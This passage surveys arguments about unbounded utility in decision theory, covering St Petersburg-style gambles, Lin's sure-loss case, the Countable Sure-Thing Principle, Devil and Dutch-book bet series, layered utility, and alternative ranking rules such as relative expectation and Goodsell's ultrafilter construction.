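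The most serious objection is that expected utility still diverges. Alex Mennen points out in *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* that Hanson's argument gives no reason to think the expected population is finite. The penalty applies to hypotheses on which one person affects N others, but not to those on which N people exist and nobody has special influence. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, these unpenalized hypotheses are enough to make expected utility infinite.

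Mennen argues that the problem remains even if an agent ignores lives it can't affect. The argument uses hypotheses on which the agent has many copies, who all choose as it does. Suppose there are N copies, and one in ten billion of them meets a fraudulent stranger. A policy of paying then wastes a huge amount of money. If there are instead N² copies, and N of them meet honest strangers who each control the fate of N others, paying saves N² lives, which easily outweighs the waste. But it is far more probable that N² copies exist and all the strangers are frauds, in which case refusing is better. If there are N³ copies, and N² of them meet honest strangers, paying is better again. Mennen compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose running total depends on where one stops.

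The sum would converge if each universe had a fixed amount of some quantity to divide among its inhabitants, and each life counted in proportion to its share. Yudkowsky tentatively describes such a picture, in which simpler universes have more of this quantity and the inhabitants of each universe share it equally. Doubling a universe's population would then halve the weight of every life in it. Mennen agrees that expected utility would be finite, but only because utility would be bounded, assuming a limit on how good each life can be. Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that such a quantity exists and, if it doesn't, no clear reason to care less about people in one part of the universe than in another.

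## Sure losses and the sure-thing principle for infinitely many cases

For someone with unbounded utility, a St Petersburg ticket is worth more than any prize it could pay, so finding out what it pays is always a disappointment. Russell and Isaacs use this to construct a case in which a woman called Lin loses money however the coins land.

### Lin's trip

Lin values every dollar equally, ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected payoff, and respects dominance. She owns ticket A, for a St Petersburg gamble with prizes in dollars. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and ticket B, for the same gamble on a different coin, in exchange for A. After paying $50 for the round trip, she would have B and an extra $50, which she prefers to A, so she sets off.

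On the stranger's porch, she learns from her phone that B's first head came on the fourth toss, so B pays $16 and the trade would give her $116. She doesn't know yet what A pays, so A is still worth more to her than any sum of money. She therefore keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

She would have refused the trade whatever B paid, even if B's first head had come on the fortieth toss and the trade would have brought her about $1.1 trillion.

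| What Lin does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stays at home | A |
| Goes and trades | B + $50 |
| Goes and refuses | A − $50 |

Going and refusing leaves her exactly $50 worse off than staying at home, no matter how either coin lands. The story assumes she prefers B with $50 to A. If she doesn't, she must prefer A with $50 to B, and the same thing would happen if she owned B and the stranger owned A.

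A more farsighted Lin would predict her refusal and stay at home. Russell and Isaacs therefore change the story so that the stranger will come to her unless she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. If they meet, he will tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she would accept, whatever A pays. But for now she prefers A less $50 to B less $100, because the two tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. So she pays the $50, even though she could have kept A for nothing by meeting him and turning down the trade.

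Lin could also choose a plan at the start and stick to it. In Long Beach, this would mean trading A for $116 even though she now thinks it is worth more. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory, which would then guide only her initial choice.

She could lose much more than $50. Once she knows what A pays, she would trade A for even a one-in-a-million chance of B, because that chance still has an infinite expected payoff. The stranger can therefore always get her to accept a trade she would have thought terrible a moment earlier, by telling her what A pays.

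### Information, regret and advice

People who maximize expected utility normally have no reason to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1966 under ideal conditions, which include knowing exactly what one has learned. A person can ignore the new information and choose as she would have anyway. She changes her choice only if another option has higher expected utility given what she has learned. Averaged over everything she might learn, these changes can't lower her expected utility.

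The averaging fails in Lin's case. Whatever the result of B, she would prefer to refuse the trade once she learned it, but until then she prefers to accept it. If she thinks the tickets are equally good, she would pay any amount below $100 to have her phone taken away before she could look at it. She would then trade and end up with B plus $50, minus what she had paid, which she prefers to A minus $50.

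She also violates what Frank Arntzenius calls Piaf's maxim, which holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. If Lin trades without looking at her phone, she is certain to regret it when she finds out what B pays.

Arntzenius supports the maxim with an example about advice. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's initial beliefs and utilities learns the outcome of B. He is not allowed to tell her the outcome, but he may tell her what to do. It seems that she should follow his advice, since he differs from her only in knowing more. He will advise her to keep A, but she would rather trade.

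The friend would give this advice whatever he had learned, so Lin learns nothing about B from hearing it. A second friend, who had found out what A pays, would be just as certain to recommend the trade. Both friends know more than Lin does, and she can predict what each will say, but she can't follow both. She isn't being stubborn when she rejects one friend's advice, because anyone with her preferences would have to do the same.

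### The principle that Lin violates

Lin's preferences after learning a result don't fit the preferences she had before. Russell and Isaacs state the fit they lack as the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. It applies to any finite or infinite list of events where exactly one must happen and each has a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better given at least one event, it is better overall.

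When the number of events is finite, the Countable Sure-Thing Principle is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle under standard background assumptions. Dominance is the special case in which each event determines the outcome of both options. The Countable Sure-Thing Principle is stronger than Dominance because it also applies when the events leave the outcomes uncertain.

We can show that Lin violates the principle by dividing the possibilities in two ways. If we divide them by the toss on which A's first head comes, then in each case A pays a known sum, so B is better. According to the principle, B is then better than A overall. But if we divide them by the toss on which B's first head comes, the same reasoning implies that A is better than B overall, which contradicts the first conclusion.

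Russell and Isaacs also give a proof that uses only one St Petersburg gamble. The gamble is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of copies of itself with those same probabilities, since getting the gamble whatever happens is the same as getting the gamble. The gamble is better than every prize, so the mixture of copies should be better than the mixture of prizes. But both mixtures are the same gamble, so it would have to be better than itself.

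### The two-envelope argument

A pair of gambles that Goodsell describes shows the conflict without any trading. Both depend on the same fair coin:

- The first-toss gamble is the ordinary St Petersburg gamble, which counts tosses from the first one.
- The second-toss gamble ignores the opening toss and starts counting from the next one. It pays 2^n if the first head after the opening toss takes n more tosses.

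Suppose we learn that the second-toss gamble took n tosses, so it pays 2^n for certain. The first-toss gamble pays 2 if the first toss was heads. If the first toss was tails, that gamble took n + 1 tosses and pays 2^(n+1). The two outcomes are equally likely, so the first-toss gamble's expected utility is (2 + 2^(n+1))/2 = 2^n + 1.

| n | Second-toss gamble | First-toss gamble | Average for the first-toss gamble |
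|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 or 32 | 17 |

The first-toss gamble is better by 1 for every n, so by the Countable Sure-Thing Principle it is better overall. But both gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, and by stochastic equivalence any two such gambles are equally good.

This is a version of the two-envelope paradox, which Barry Nalebuff published in 1989. In the usual story, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Someone who opens her envelope would prefer the other one whatever sum she finds, given suitable probabilities for the amounts.

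Goodsell shows that giving up stochastic equivalence for gambles with infinitely many outcomes is not enough to keep the principle. He adds a third gamble, which pays 2^n if a different coin first lands heads on its nth toss, and applies stochastic equivalence only to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

1. Compare the first-toss gamble with the new one. Divide the possibilities according to the longer of the two counts, so that the nth event occurs if one coin took n tosses and the other took no more than n.
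2. Given any of these events, each gamble has only finitely many possible prizes, and they have the same probabilities. If the longer count is 2, for example, each gamble pays 4 with probability 3/5 and 2 with probability 2/5. So the gambles are equally good given each event, and therefore equally good overall.
3. The same argument shows that the second-toss gamble is as good as the new one. The first-toss and second-toss gambles must then be equally good, which contradicts the table.

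Someone who accepts the Countable Sure-Thing Principle can't avoid the contradiction by leaving the infinite gambles unranked either. Goodsell needs completeness only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the rankings of the infinite gambles follow from the principle itself.

### Contradictions without numerical utilities

The conflict can also arise before anyone assigns numbers to outcomes. A short impossibility result uses only three principles about preferences:

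- Antisymmetry: it is never the case that one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than the first.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome b and an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. So b is worse than an even chance of b or the first outcome, and each outcome in the series is worse than an even chance of b or the next one.
- Dominance for mixtures: if each gamble on one list is worse than its counterpart on another, then a mixture of the gambles on the first list is worse than a mixture of those on the second with the same probabilities. The lists may be infinite.

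Call the outcomes x, y, z and so on, and consider the gamble that yields b with probability 1/2, x with probability 1/4, y with probability 1/8, z with probability 1/16, and so on. Now replace b with an even chance of b or x, x with an even chance of b or y, y with an even chance of b or z, and so on. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble must be better than the old one.

But the probabilities haven't changed. The chance of b is still 1/2 (half of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), the chance of x is still 1/4 (half of 1/2), and the chance of y is still 1/8 (half of 1/4). The gamble is therefore better than itself, which violates antisymmetry. The proof doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive.

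A stronger result weakens the dominance principle and assumes that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad:

- Antisymmetry: as before.
- Symmetric unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, alternately better and worse than b, in which half the chance of the next outcome is always more than enough to outweigh the one before.
- Weak dominance: a mixture of gambles that are all better than a certain outcome is better than that outcome, and a mixture of gambles that are all worse than it is worse. This also applies to infinite mixtures.

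A coin game illustrates the proof. It pays 1 if the first head comes on toss 1, −3 on toss 2, 9 on toss 3, −27 on toss 4, 81 on toss 5, and so on. In each pair of neighboring tosses, the earlier is twice as likely to produce the first head, which gives the average payoffs below.

| One way to divide the tosses | Average payoff | Another way | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −1/3 | 1 | 1 |
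| 3 or 4 | −3 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | −27 | 4 or 5 | 9 |

The game is worse than nothing in every case under one division and better than nothing in every case under the other, so weak dominance requires it to be both worse and better than nothing overall.

Weakening the dominance principle further, so that it concludes only "at least as good" or "no better", would not help. The game is no better than a payoff of 0 in every case of one division, and at least as good as a payoff of 1 in every case of the other. By the weakened principle and transitivity, a payoff of 0 would then be at least as good as a payoff of 1.

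If utility is unbounded only above, someone can count all gambles of the St Petersburg kind as equally good and still satisfy the "at least as good" part of the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. She would have to be indifferent between a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of a ticket for such a gamble, but she wouldn't contradict herself. If utility is unbounded in both directions, she can't do this consistently unless she excludes some infinite gambles from her preferences altogether.

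### Endless series of bets

Other arguments for a bound rely on infinitely many choices. In *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*, van der Rijt (2006) imagines that the Devil wants to ruin a perfectly rational man but can't do so without his consent. The Devil offers him a 99.9 percent chance of multiplying his wealth by 100 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything. If the man wins, he gets the same offer again. If he becomes so rich that the offer no longer tempts him, the Devil increases the prize.

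Suppose the man's utility is the square root of his wealth. Each win multiplies his utility by 10, so each bet multiplies his expected utility by 9.99, and he always accepts. His chance of still having any money is about 37 percent after 1,000 rounds and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. If he never stops, he is certain to lose everything eventually.

Van der Rijt proves that the Devil can always find a tempting prize at some fixed chance of winning if and only if utility is unbounded. If it is unbounded, some prize has more than enough utility to make up for the risk, however rich the man already is. With bounded utility, he will refuse once he is close enough to the bound. Suppose his utility is x/(x + 100), where x is his wealth in ducats, so that the bound is 1. At 99,900 ducats his utility is 0.999, so no prize is worth a 0.1 percent risk of losing them all.

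No bet in this argument needs to have infinite expected utility. The Devil can set the prizes so low that the man's total expected gain is as small as we like, however many rounds he plans to play. Van der Rijt therefore considers the argument stronger than the St Petersburg paradox.

However, van der Rijt wrongly calculates the expected utility of never stopping as the limit of the expected utilities of playing 1 round, 2 rounds, 3 rounds and so on, which would make never stopping better than all of those plans. Someone who never stops is certain to be ruined, so the expected utility of never stopping is the utility of having nothing. A gambler who chose a complete plan in advance would never choose this one. The gambler's difficulty is that there is no best plan, because playing one more round always looks better than stopping.

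That difficulty can also arise with bounded utility. Van der Rijt mentions a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about a bottle of wine that gets better every day, so its owner always has a reason to wait and never drinks it. The wine could improve toward a limit, like the reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. In both cases, waiting forever is the worst plan, although waiting one more step always seems worthwhile.

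The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that unbounded utility exposes people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem favorable but together guarantee a loss. The St Petersburg coin is enough to construct one. Each bet in the table loses if the first head comes on a particular toss and wins if it comes on the next.

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first head comes on toss 1 | 3 if it comes on toss 2 | 1/4 |
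| 2 | 4 if it comes on toss 2 | 9 if it comes on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if it comes on toss 3 | 21 if it comes on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if it comes on toss 4 | 45 if it comes on toss 5 | 1/32 |

The series continues this way, with each loss 1 greater than the gain from the previous bet. Someone who takes every bet loses exactly 1 whatever happens. If the first head comes on toss 3, for example, she wins 9 on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. But the loss is guaranteed only if she takes all the bets. If she takes only the first million, her expected gain is positive, because she keeps a small chance of an enormous win.

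### Does a sure loss show irrationality?

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that in infinite cases, rationality doesn't require people to avoid options that are sure to turn out worse than others. Russell and Isaacs separate two arguments for this claim.

One argument is that if people have infinitely many strategies and each is dominated by another, we can't blame them for choosing a dominated strategy, because they can't avoid it. Russell and Isaacs accept this as a reply to puzzles such as McGee's, but it doesn't apply to Lin. She has only three strategies, and the one that dominates her choice, staying at home, is not itself dominated. Only the number of results she might read on her phone is infinite. Russell and Isaacs consider this ordinary, because people who look out of a window don't have a finite list of what they might see.

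The other argument does apply to Lin. It treats her as two people, one who decides to travel and one who decides whether to trade. Each chooses reasonably given what she knows and what the other will do, just as two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can each choose rationally and end up with a bad result for both. On this view, the loss shows only that Lin can't control her future self.

Russell and Isaacs reply that this argument has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle and lose money in the same way. Allais's choices provide an example. Suppose a ball will be drawn from an urn with 100 numbered balls, and a woman will win $500,000 if the number is from 1 to 11. Like most people, she would rather win $2,500,000 if the number is from 1 to 10, so she pays $1 to switch.

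She then learns that the number is between 1 and 11. If she still has the preference most people show in Allais's other choice, she now prefers $500,000 for certain to a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, so she pays another $1 to switch back. She has lost $2, and would have lost $1 if the number had been above 11, so either way she would have done better to keep her original bet. Many decision theorists take this as evidence that her preferences are irrational, and Russell and Isaacs think they should judge Lin's the same way.

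Russell and Isaacs also doubt that the argument must treat Lin as one agent who has to keep her choices consistent over time. It can appeal instead to her hypothetical preferences, meaning what she now endorses doing if she learns a given result. Even if she never makes the trip, she endorses trading as a plan, yet for each possible result she also endorses refusing if she learns it.

Russell and Isaacs's reply is convincing against anyone who accepts the ordinary sure-thing principle on the grounds that violating it leads to sure losses. But there are other reasons to accept the principle, and they concede that some of these, such as arguments about the long run, don't extend so easily to infinitely many cases. Someone could also accept it simply because it seems obvious that outcomes in different events contribute independently to an option's value.

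A defender of unbounded utility can also keep the Countable Sure-Thing Principle for every gamble with a finite expected utility. The expected utility of such a gamble is the average of its expected utilities given each event, even if there are infinitely many events. So if one of these gambles is better than another given every event, it is better overall. Limiting the principle like this removes the contradiction and changes nothing in ordinary choices. But it doesn't stop Lin from losing $50, so the defender must still accept that a rational person could make her trip.

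Goodsell thinks that failures of the unrestricted principle may be just another surprising consequence of infinity, and that they don't force anyone to abandon dominance altogether. He acknowledges that the principle is tempting. If a person knows she is about to learn something that will make her prefer one gamble, it seems she shouldn't have to wait for the news to prefer it. To support his view, he proves that unbounded utility is consistent with a theory that keeps dominance, completeness, stochastic equivalence and the ordinary sure-thing principle. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would therefore be going too far if they meant that people may choose an option that is sure to turn out worse than another.

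### Layers of bounded utility

If the Countable Sure-Thing Principle is a requirement of rationality, the next question is which preferences satisfy it. Russell and Isaacs answer this for gambles with known probabilities and at most a countable infinity of outcomes. Their Equivalence Theorem states that if preferences are complete and transitive, these four conditions are equivalent:

- Countable independence: this is Blackwell and Girshick's axiom, the version of the Countable Sure-Thing Principle for mixtures. Replacing gambles in a mixture with better ones, even infinitely many of them, improves the mixture.
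- The extended outcome principle: we can add imaginary outcomes until every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome, without violating independence or dominance.
- Limitedness, together with the ordinary independence axiom: there is no endless series of gambles each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline.
- Layered utility: each outcome has a series of utilities, ranked by importance and all between −1 and 1. To compare two gambles, we calculate their expected utilities in the most important layer and move on to the next only if they are tied.

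Each condition leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first.

1. Assume countable independence. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six may be worth a sixth of a dollar, although no coin has that value. We can fill such gaps by treating the gambles themselves as new outcomes. A gamble on these new outcomes is as good as the ordinary gamble with the same overall probabilities. Countable independence guarantees that dominance still holds after this change, so the extended outcome principle follows.
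2. Now assume the extended outcome principle, which includes ordinary independence. If limitedness failed, we could combine an endless series of ever better gambles into a St Petersburg gamble that is better than everything it could yield. But no outcome, real or imaginary, could be exactly as good as that gamble, for the same reason that none is a fair exchange for a St Petersburg ticket.
3. Next assume limitedness and ordinary independence. Russell proved in 2020 that a layered utility function then exists. Limitedness has two parts here. Gambles that are only finitely better than one another can't keep getting better without limit, so each layer has a bound. There is also no endless series of gambles each infinitely better than the last, so any collection of layers has a most important member.
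4. Finally, assume layered utility and take two lists of gambles, with each gamble on the second list at least as good as its counterpart on the first. Find the most important layer in which any pair with positive probability differs. The two mixtures tie in every more important layer. In this layer, every pair that differs favors the second list, so the second mixture is better. If no pair differs in any layer, the mixtures are equally good. Either way, countable independence holds.

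Maggie's preferences about the aquarium, the park and staying home show why this is weaker than requiring a bounded, real-valued utility function. Her preferences have two layers, first her chance of the aquarium and then her chance of the park, but no real-valued utility function represents them. Suppose home had utility 0, the park 1 and the aquarium a million. Then a one-in-two-million chance of the aquarium, with home otherwise, would have an expected utility of 1/2, which is less than the utility of a certain trip to the park. But Maggie prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park, so no finite utility for the aquarium is high enough.

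Her preferences nevertheless satisfy limitedness. If she starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of the park, and home otherwise, she can double that chance nine times before another doubling would take the probability above 1. She can then move to something infinitely better, such as a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium, and double that 19 times. After that, nothing is twice as good. Every such series ends after finitely many steps, so no one can construct a St Petersburg gamble from her preferences. She can't lose money as Lin did, although she would give up the park for an arbitrarily small chance of the aquarium.

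The Countable Sure-Thing Principle alone rules out unbounded real-valued utility but allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, so it doesn't require a bound in the usual sense. Adding the Archimedean axiom excludes preferences like Maggie's, and a single layer of bounded utilities is then enough.

The number of layers can be infinite, but only in one direction. Someone can give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. She can't do the reverse, making each day infinitely more important than the one before, because any gamble that yields a single good day, with a positive probability of it falling on each future day, would then be better than every one of its possible outcomes. Unlike the St Petersburg gamble, this one doesn't need carefully chosen probabilities, because even a tiny chance of a later good day outweighs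 the certainty of an earlier one.

A bound on the most important layer isn't enough. In an example from Russell and Isaacs, an outcome whose first utility is x has a second utility of 1/x, where x can be arbitrarily close to 0. The first layer is bounded, and no two different outcomes tie in it, but the second layer still matters because mixtures of outcomes can tie. We can mix each of the outcomes (1/4, 4), (1/8, 8), (1/16, 16) and so on with (1, 1), choosing the probabilities so that every mixture has an expected utility of 1/2 in the first layer. The mixtures' expected utilities in the second layer are then 3, 5, 9 and so on without limit, so they can serve as the prizes of a St Petersburg gamble.

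Russell and Isaacs find the layered structure surprising and don't claim that it is intuitively appealing. They also have doubts about the principle that leads to it. They discuss McGee's complaint that a bound would make us nearly indifferent to happiness far enough in the future, and an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. In the example, Methuselah says that however small the chance of living longer, he would prefer it to a certain dollar if it offered enough extra years. This seems coherent, but if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar, no layered utility function can represent his preferences.

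Given Methuselah's preferences, there can be a gamble that would give him some finite number of extra years, but for which he would gladly stake any finite number of years. He would then be open to the same losses as Lin, but in years of life instead of dollars. Russell and Isaacs think he seems reasonable, but they also think the arguments against such preferences are strong, and they say they don't know what to think.

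## Decision rules for gambles without an expected utility

Anyone who keeps unbounded utility, and accepts that a rational person could make Lin's trip, still has to choose between gambles that expected utility cannot rank. Dominance settles some of these choices. The sweetened St Petersburg gamble pays 1 more than the plain one however the coin lands, so it is better. But suppose the sweetened gamble pays 1 less than the plain one if the first head comes on toss 100, and 1 more otherwise. Dominance no longer applies, even though the player is almost certain to do better with the sweetened gamble. A good rule for such cases would agree with expected utility wherever expected utility can rank the gambles, and would also rank gambles where it can't.

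### Averaging the differences

In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a rule that compares two gambles directly instead of valuing each on its own. For each way things could turn out, we subtract the second gamble's utility from the first's and multiply the difference by the probability of that outcome. The sum of these products is the relative expectation of the first gamble over the second. If it is positive, the first gamble is better.

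Goodsell illustrates the rule with a single coin toss. One gamble pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and another pays 6 on heads and 2 on tails. The differences are 4 and −2, which average 1, so the first gamble is better by 1. Their expected utilities, 5 and 4, also differ by 1. The two methods agree whenever both gambles have finite expected utilities.

The sweetened St Petersburg gamble pays 1 more than the plain one on every toss, so its relative expectation is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With the penalty on toss 100, the relative expectation is 1 − 1/2^99, which is still positive. The rule also solves the problem of the tea drinker who might receive a St Petersburg ticket. If the ticket would pay the same whichever drink she chose, its payoff cancels out, and tea is better than coffee by 2.

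However, relative expectation cannot compare two St Petersburg gambles that use different coins. If the first coin lands heads immediately, the first gamble pays only 2, and the second is expected to pay infinitely more. The second coin is equally likely to land heads immediately, which would give the first gamble the infinite expected advantage. The expected difference between the gambles therefore combines infinite gains with infinite losses and is undefined, so the rule doesn't even imply that the two gambles are equally good.

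The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty, which Martin Peterson raised in 2013. Two games pay the usual prizes, but one adds a St Petersburg ticket if the first head comes on toss 2, and the other adds it if the first head comes on toss 3. The first game seems clearly better, because it gives a 1/4 chance of the ticket instead of 1/8. But its expected payoff is infinitely higher than the second game's if the first head comes on toss 2 and infinitely lower if it comes on toss 3, so the relative expectation is again undefined.

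In 2019 the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed ordering each gamble's outcomes from worst to best, then comparing the worst 1 percent of one gamble with the worst 1 percent of the other, and so on up to the best, using slices as thin as necessary. Two St Petersburg gambles on different fair coins match at every point, so they are equally good. The method also ranks the ordinary gamble below one on a coin that lands heads only 40 percent of the time. Even if the second gamble pays just 1 for heads on the first toss, its better chances at the large prizes give it an infinite advantage.

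Paul Bartha developed a different version, which measures gambles by mixing them. To measure how much better St Petersburg plus 1 is than the plain gamble, he would mix the plain gamble with St Petersburg plus 2 and find the chance of getting the latter that makes the mixture exactly as good as St Petersburg plus 1. If that chance is one half, the first extra unit is worth as much as the second. The encyclopedia notes that, oddly, two gambles can have the same relative utility in Bartha's theory even though one is better.

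McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, amends a version of relative expectation proposed by Colyvan and Alan Hájek. The aim is to extend expected utility theory conservatively, adding new verdicts without changing the old ones. McCutcheon also argues that many gambles said to have no expectation actually have a value between finite limits. The argument uses anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence and position. McCutcheon assumes that the player gives some probability to the theory that a single limit applies to the expected utility of every possible gamble, and that there is a limit on how much utility anyone can gain in a fixed amount of time. Someone who thinks a moment of pleasure could be arbitrarily intense would reject the second assumption.

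### Averaging over many plays

Kenny Easwaran, also in 2008, considered what happens when someone repeats a gamble. If the gamble has a finite expected utility, then with probability 1 the average result settles on that value as the number of plays grows. In the Pasadena game, whose gains and losses each add up to infinity, the average never settles. But if the player fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, the average is almost certain to be as close as we like to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Easwaran calls this number the game's weak expectation and proposes valuing the game at it. The Altadena game, which pays 1 more, is then worth about 1.69.

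ln 2 is a fair price only if the player must fix the number of plays in advance. Easwaran points out that if she can decide after each play whether to continue, she can almost certainly make as much profit as she wants, however high the price per play. It's also unclear why someone who will play only once should care about the average over a million plays.

A gamble has a weak expectation only if very large gains and losses are rare enough that the chance of a result of size t or more, multiplied by t, shrinks to zero as t grows. For the Pasadena game, the chance of a result of size 2^n/n or more is 2/2^n, so the product is 2/n, which shrinks to zero. For the alternating gamble, which pays (−2)^n, the chance of a result of size 2^n or more is also 2/2^n, but the product is always 2. The same is true of the symmetrical gamble, so however many times someone plays it, their average result is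 never almost certain to be close to 0.

In 2014 Easwaran examined a more inclusive method based on principal values. We ignore all outcomes with utilities above t or below −t, calculate the expected utility of the rest, and see whether it approaches a number as t grows. It does for the symmetrical gamble, because every gain has a matching loss.

| Gamble | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Principal value |
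|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg plus 1, compared with St Petersburg | Better by 1 | No finite value for either | No finite value for either |
| St Petersburg on another coin, compared with St Petersburg | Undefined | No finite value for either | No finite value for either |
| Pasadena, compared with a sure outcome | Undefined | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Symmetrical, compared with a sure outcome | Undefined | None | 0 |
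| Alternating, compared with a sure outcome | Undefined | None | None |

A gamble can lose its principal value when every payoff rises by the same amount. If we add 1 to every payoff of the symmetrical gamble, its gains become 3, 5, 9, … and its losses become −1, −3, −7, …. A cutoff just above 9 includes both the gain of 9 and its partner, the loss of 7, and as such cutoffs grow, the totals approach 1. A cutoff of 8 includes the loss of 7 but not the gain of 9, and as cutoffs of this kind grow, the totals approach 1/2. The new gamble therefore has no principal value, although the original had one and the new gamble should be worth exactly 1 more. Easwaran himself holds that adding a constant to every outcome should add the same constant to a gamble's value.

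Goodsell has a more general objection to these methods. He thinks their verdicts may well be correct, but that a rule for adding up numbers is not a plausible starting point for decision theory. We need a more basic principle to explain why a gamble's value should depend on one way of adding up rather than another.

### Rankings with gaps

One response is to accept that some gambles have no exact value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne (2016) combine relative expectation with an extension of weak expectations that allows infinite values. In their theory, the amount by which one gamble is better than another can be an interval instead of a single number.

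The alternating gamble shows why an interval might be appropriate. Suppose we cap its gains and losses at t, so that larger results count as t or −t. For caps of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected utility alternates between −2/3 and −1/3, and for caps in between it lies between these values. It seems reasonable to rank the gamble above a sure −0.7 and below a sure −0.3, and to leave it unranked against any sure value from −2/3 to −1/3.

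Such gaps also create problems. A person who starts with a sure −0.4 could trade it for the gamble, and then trade the gamble for a sure −0.6. Neither trade would be for something worse, but together they would leave her 0.2 worse off. To avoid this, she would have to remember what she started with and refuse the second trade for that reason, even though it would be permissible for someone who had owned the gamble all along.

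### Goodsell's complete ranking

Goodsell's theory has no gaps. He develops it in his dissertation and in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Its axioms are mostly familiar:

- Completeness and transitivity: these apply to all gambles, including those with infinitely many outcomes.
- The finite sure-thing principle: if two gambles are equally good given some event, then whichever is better given that the event doesn't happen is better overall.
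- Stochastic dominance: if one gamble is at least as likely as another to produce something better than x, for every outcome x, then it is at least as good. If it is more likely to do so for some x, it is better.
- Unbounded utility: every outcome has a finite utility, and every real number is the utility of some outcome.
- Richness: every way of assigning outcomes to the possible results of an endless series of coin tosses is a gamble.

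Unlike Wakker's theory, this one covers the St Petersburg and Pasadena gambles. The axioms imply stochastic equivalence, independence, dominance and the expected utility rule for gambles with finitely many outcomes. They also rank some gambles that would tie if each were assigned the value ∞. For example, a 99 percent chance of a St Petersburg ticket ranks above a 1 percent chance of one.

Goodsell avoids the boundedness theorems by dropping the Archimedean axiom for gambles, although he keeps it for outcomes. Under his axioms, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a St Petersburg ticket, and otherwise nothing, is better than any guaranteed finite utility. He also gives up the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, so his theory doesn't prevent losses like Lin's.

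Since so many attractive principles conflict with unbounded utility, Goodsell needs to show that his axioms don't conflict with each other. His proof constructs a ranking that satisfies them all:

1. Choose a cap t, and count every utility above t as t and every utility below −t as −t. Every gamble now has an expected utility between −t and t.
2. Rank one gamble at least as high as another if its capped expected utility is at least as great for every cap above some level.
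3. Check the axioms. If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, a high enough cap makes no difference, so the ranking agrees with expected utility. The capped expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of those of its parts, so independence holds. Stochastic dominance holds because a gamble that dominates another still has the higher expected utility after capping, once the cap is high enough.
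4. Fill the gaps. Two gambles may keep exchanging the lead as the cap rises, so the ranking is not yet complete. To decide such cases, choose a collection of decisive sets of caps. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is decisive. The overlap of two decisive sets is decisive, and so is any set that contains a decisive set. No decisive set has a highest possible cap. One gamble is then at least as good as another if it does at least as well for a decisive set of caps.

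Mathematicians call the collection in the last step an ultrafilter. The standard proof that one exists doesn't show how to construct it, and different ultrafilters lead to different rankings. For example, the alternating gamble is better than a sure −1/2 if the caps 4, 16, 64 and so on form a decisive set, but worse if the caps 2, 8, 32 and so on do.

Goodsell also shows that the caps on gains and losses can rise at different rates. Depending on the rates, the symmetrical gamble can be better than every outcome, worse than every outcome, or exactly as good as any outcome we choose. All these rankings satisfy his axioms. So although the axioms require a ranking for every pair of gambles, they often don't determine it, and a person facing the symmetrical gamble gets little more help from them than from a theory with gaps. The proof is still useful to people who accept gaps, because it shows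 that filling them doesn't require giving up the other axioms.

### Why expected utility theory doesn't follow

Goodsell's axioms allow a ranking to disagree with expected utility even when every gamble being compared has one. The linear gamble, which pays n if the first head comes on toss n, has an expected utility of 2, but capping its payoffs at any whole number t lowers this to 2 − 2/2^t. The ranking in Goodsell's proof therefore puts the gamble below a sure 2 but above every smaller sure amount.

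We can repair this by ignoring differences that shrink to zero as the cap rises. Goodsell shows that the resulting ranking satisfies his axioms and agrees with expected utility whenever expected utility is finite. His axioms are therefore consistent with full expected utility theory but don't imply it.

Some rankings that satisfy the axioms disagree with expected utility by much more. For each whole number t, suppose we add to a gamble's capped expected utility a bonus of 2^t times the chance of a utility of t or more. If the gamble has finitely many outcomes, the bonus is zero once t is large enough. The axioms still hold, because the bonus for a mixture is the weighted average of the bonuses for its parts, and a stochastically dominant gamble never gets the smaller bonus. But the gamble that pays n with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, always gets a bonus of 2, so it ranks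 above a sure 3 even though its expected utility is only 2.

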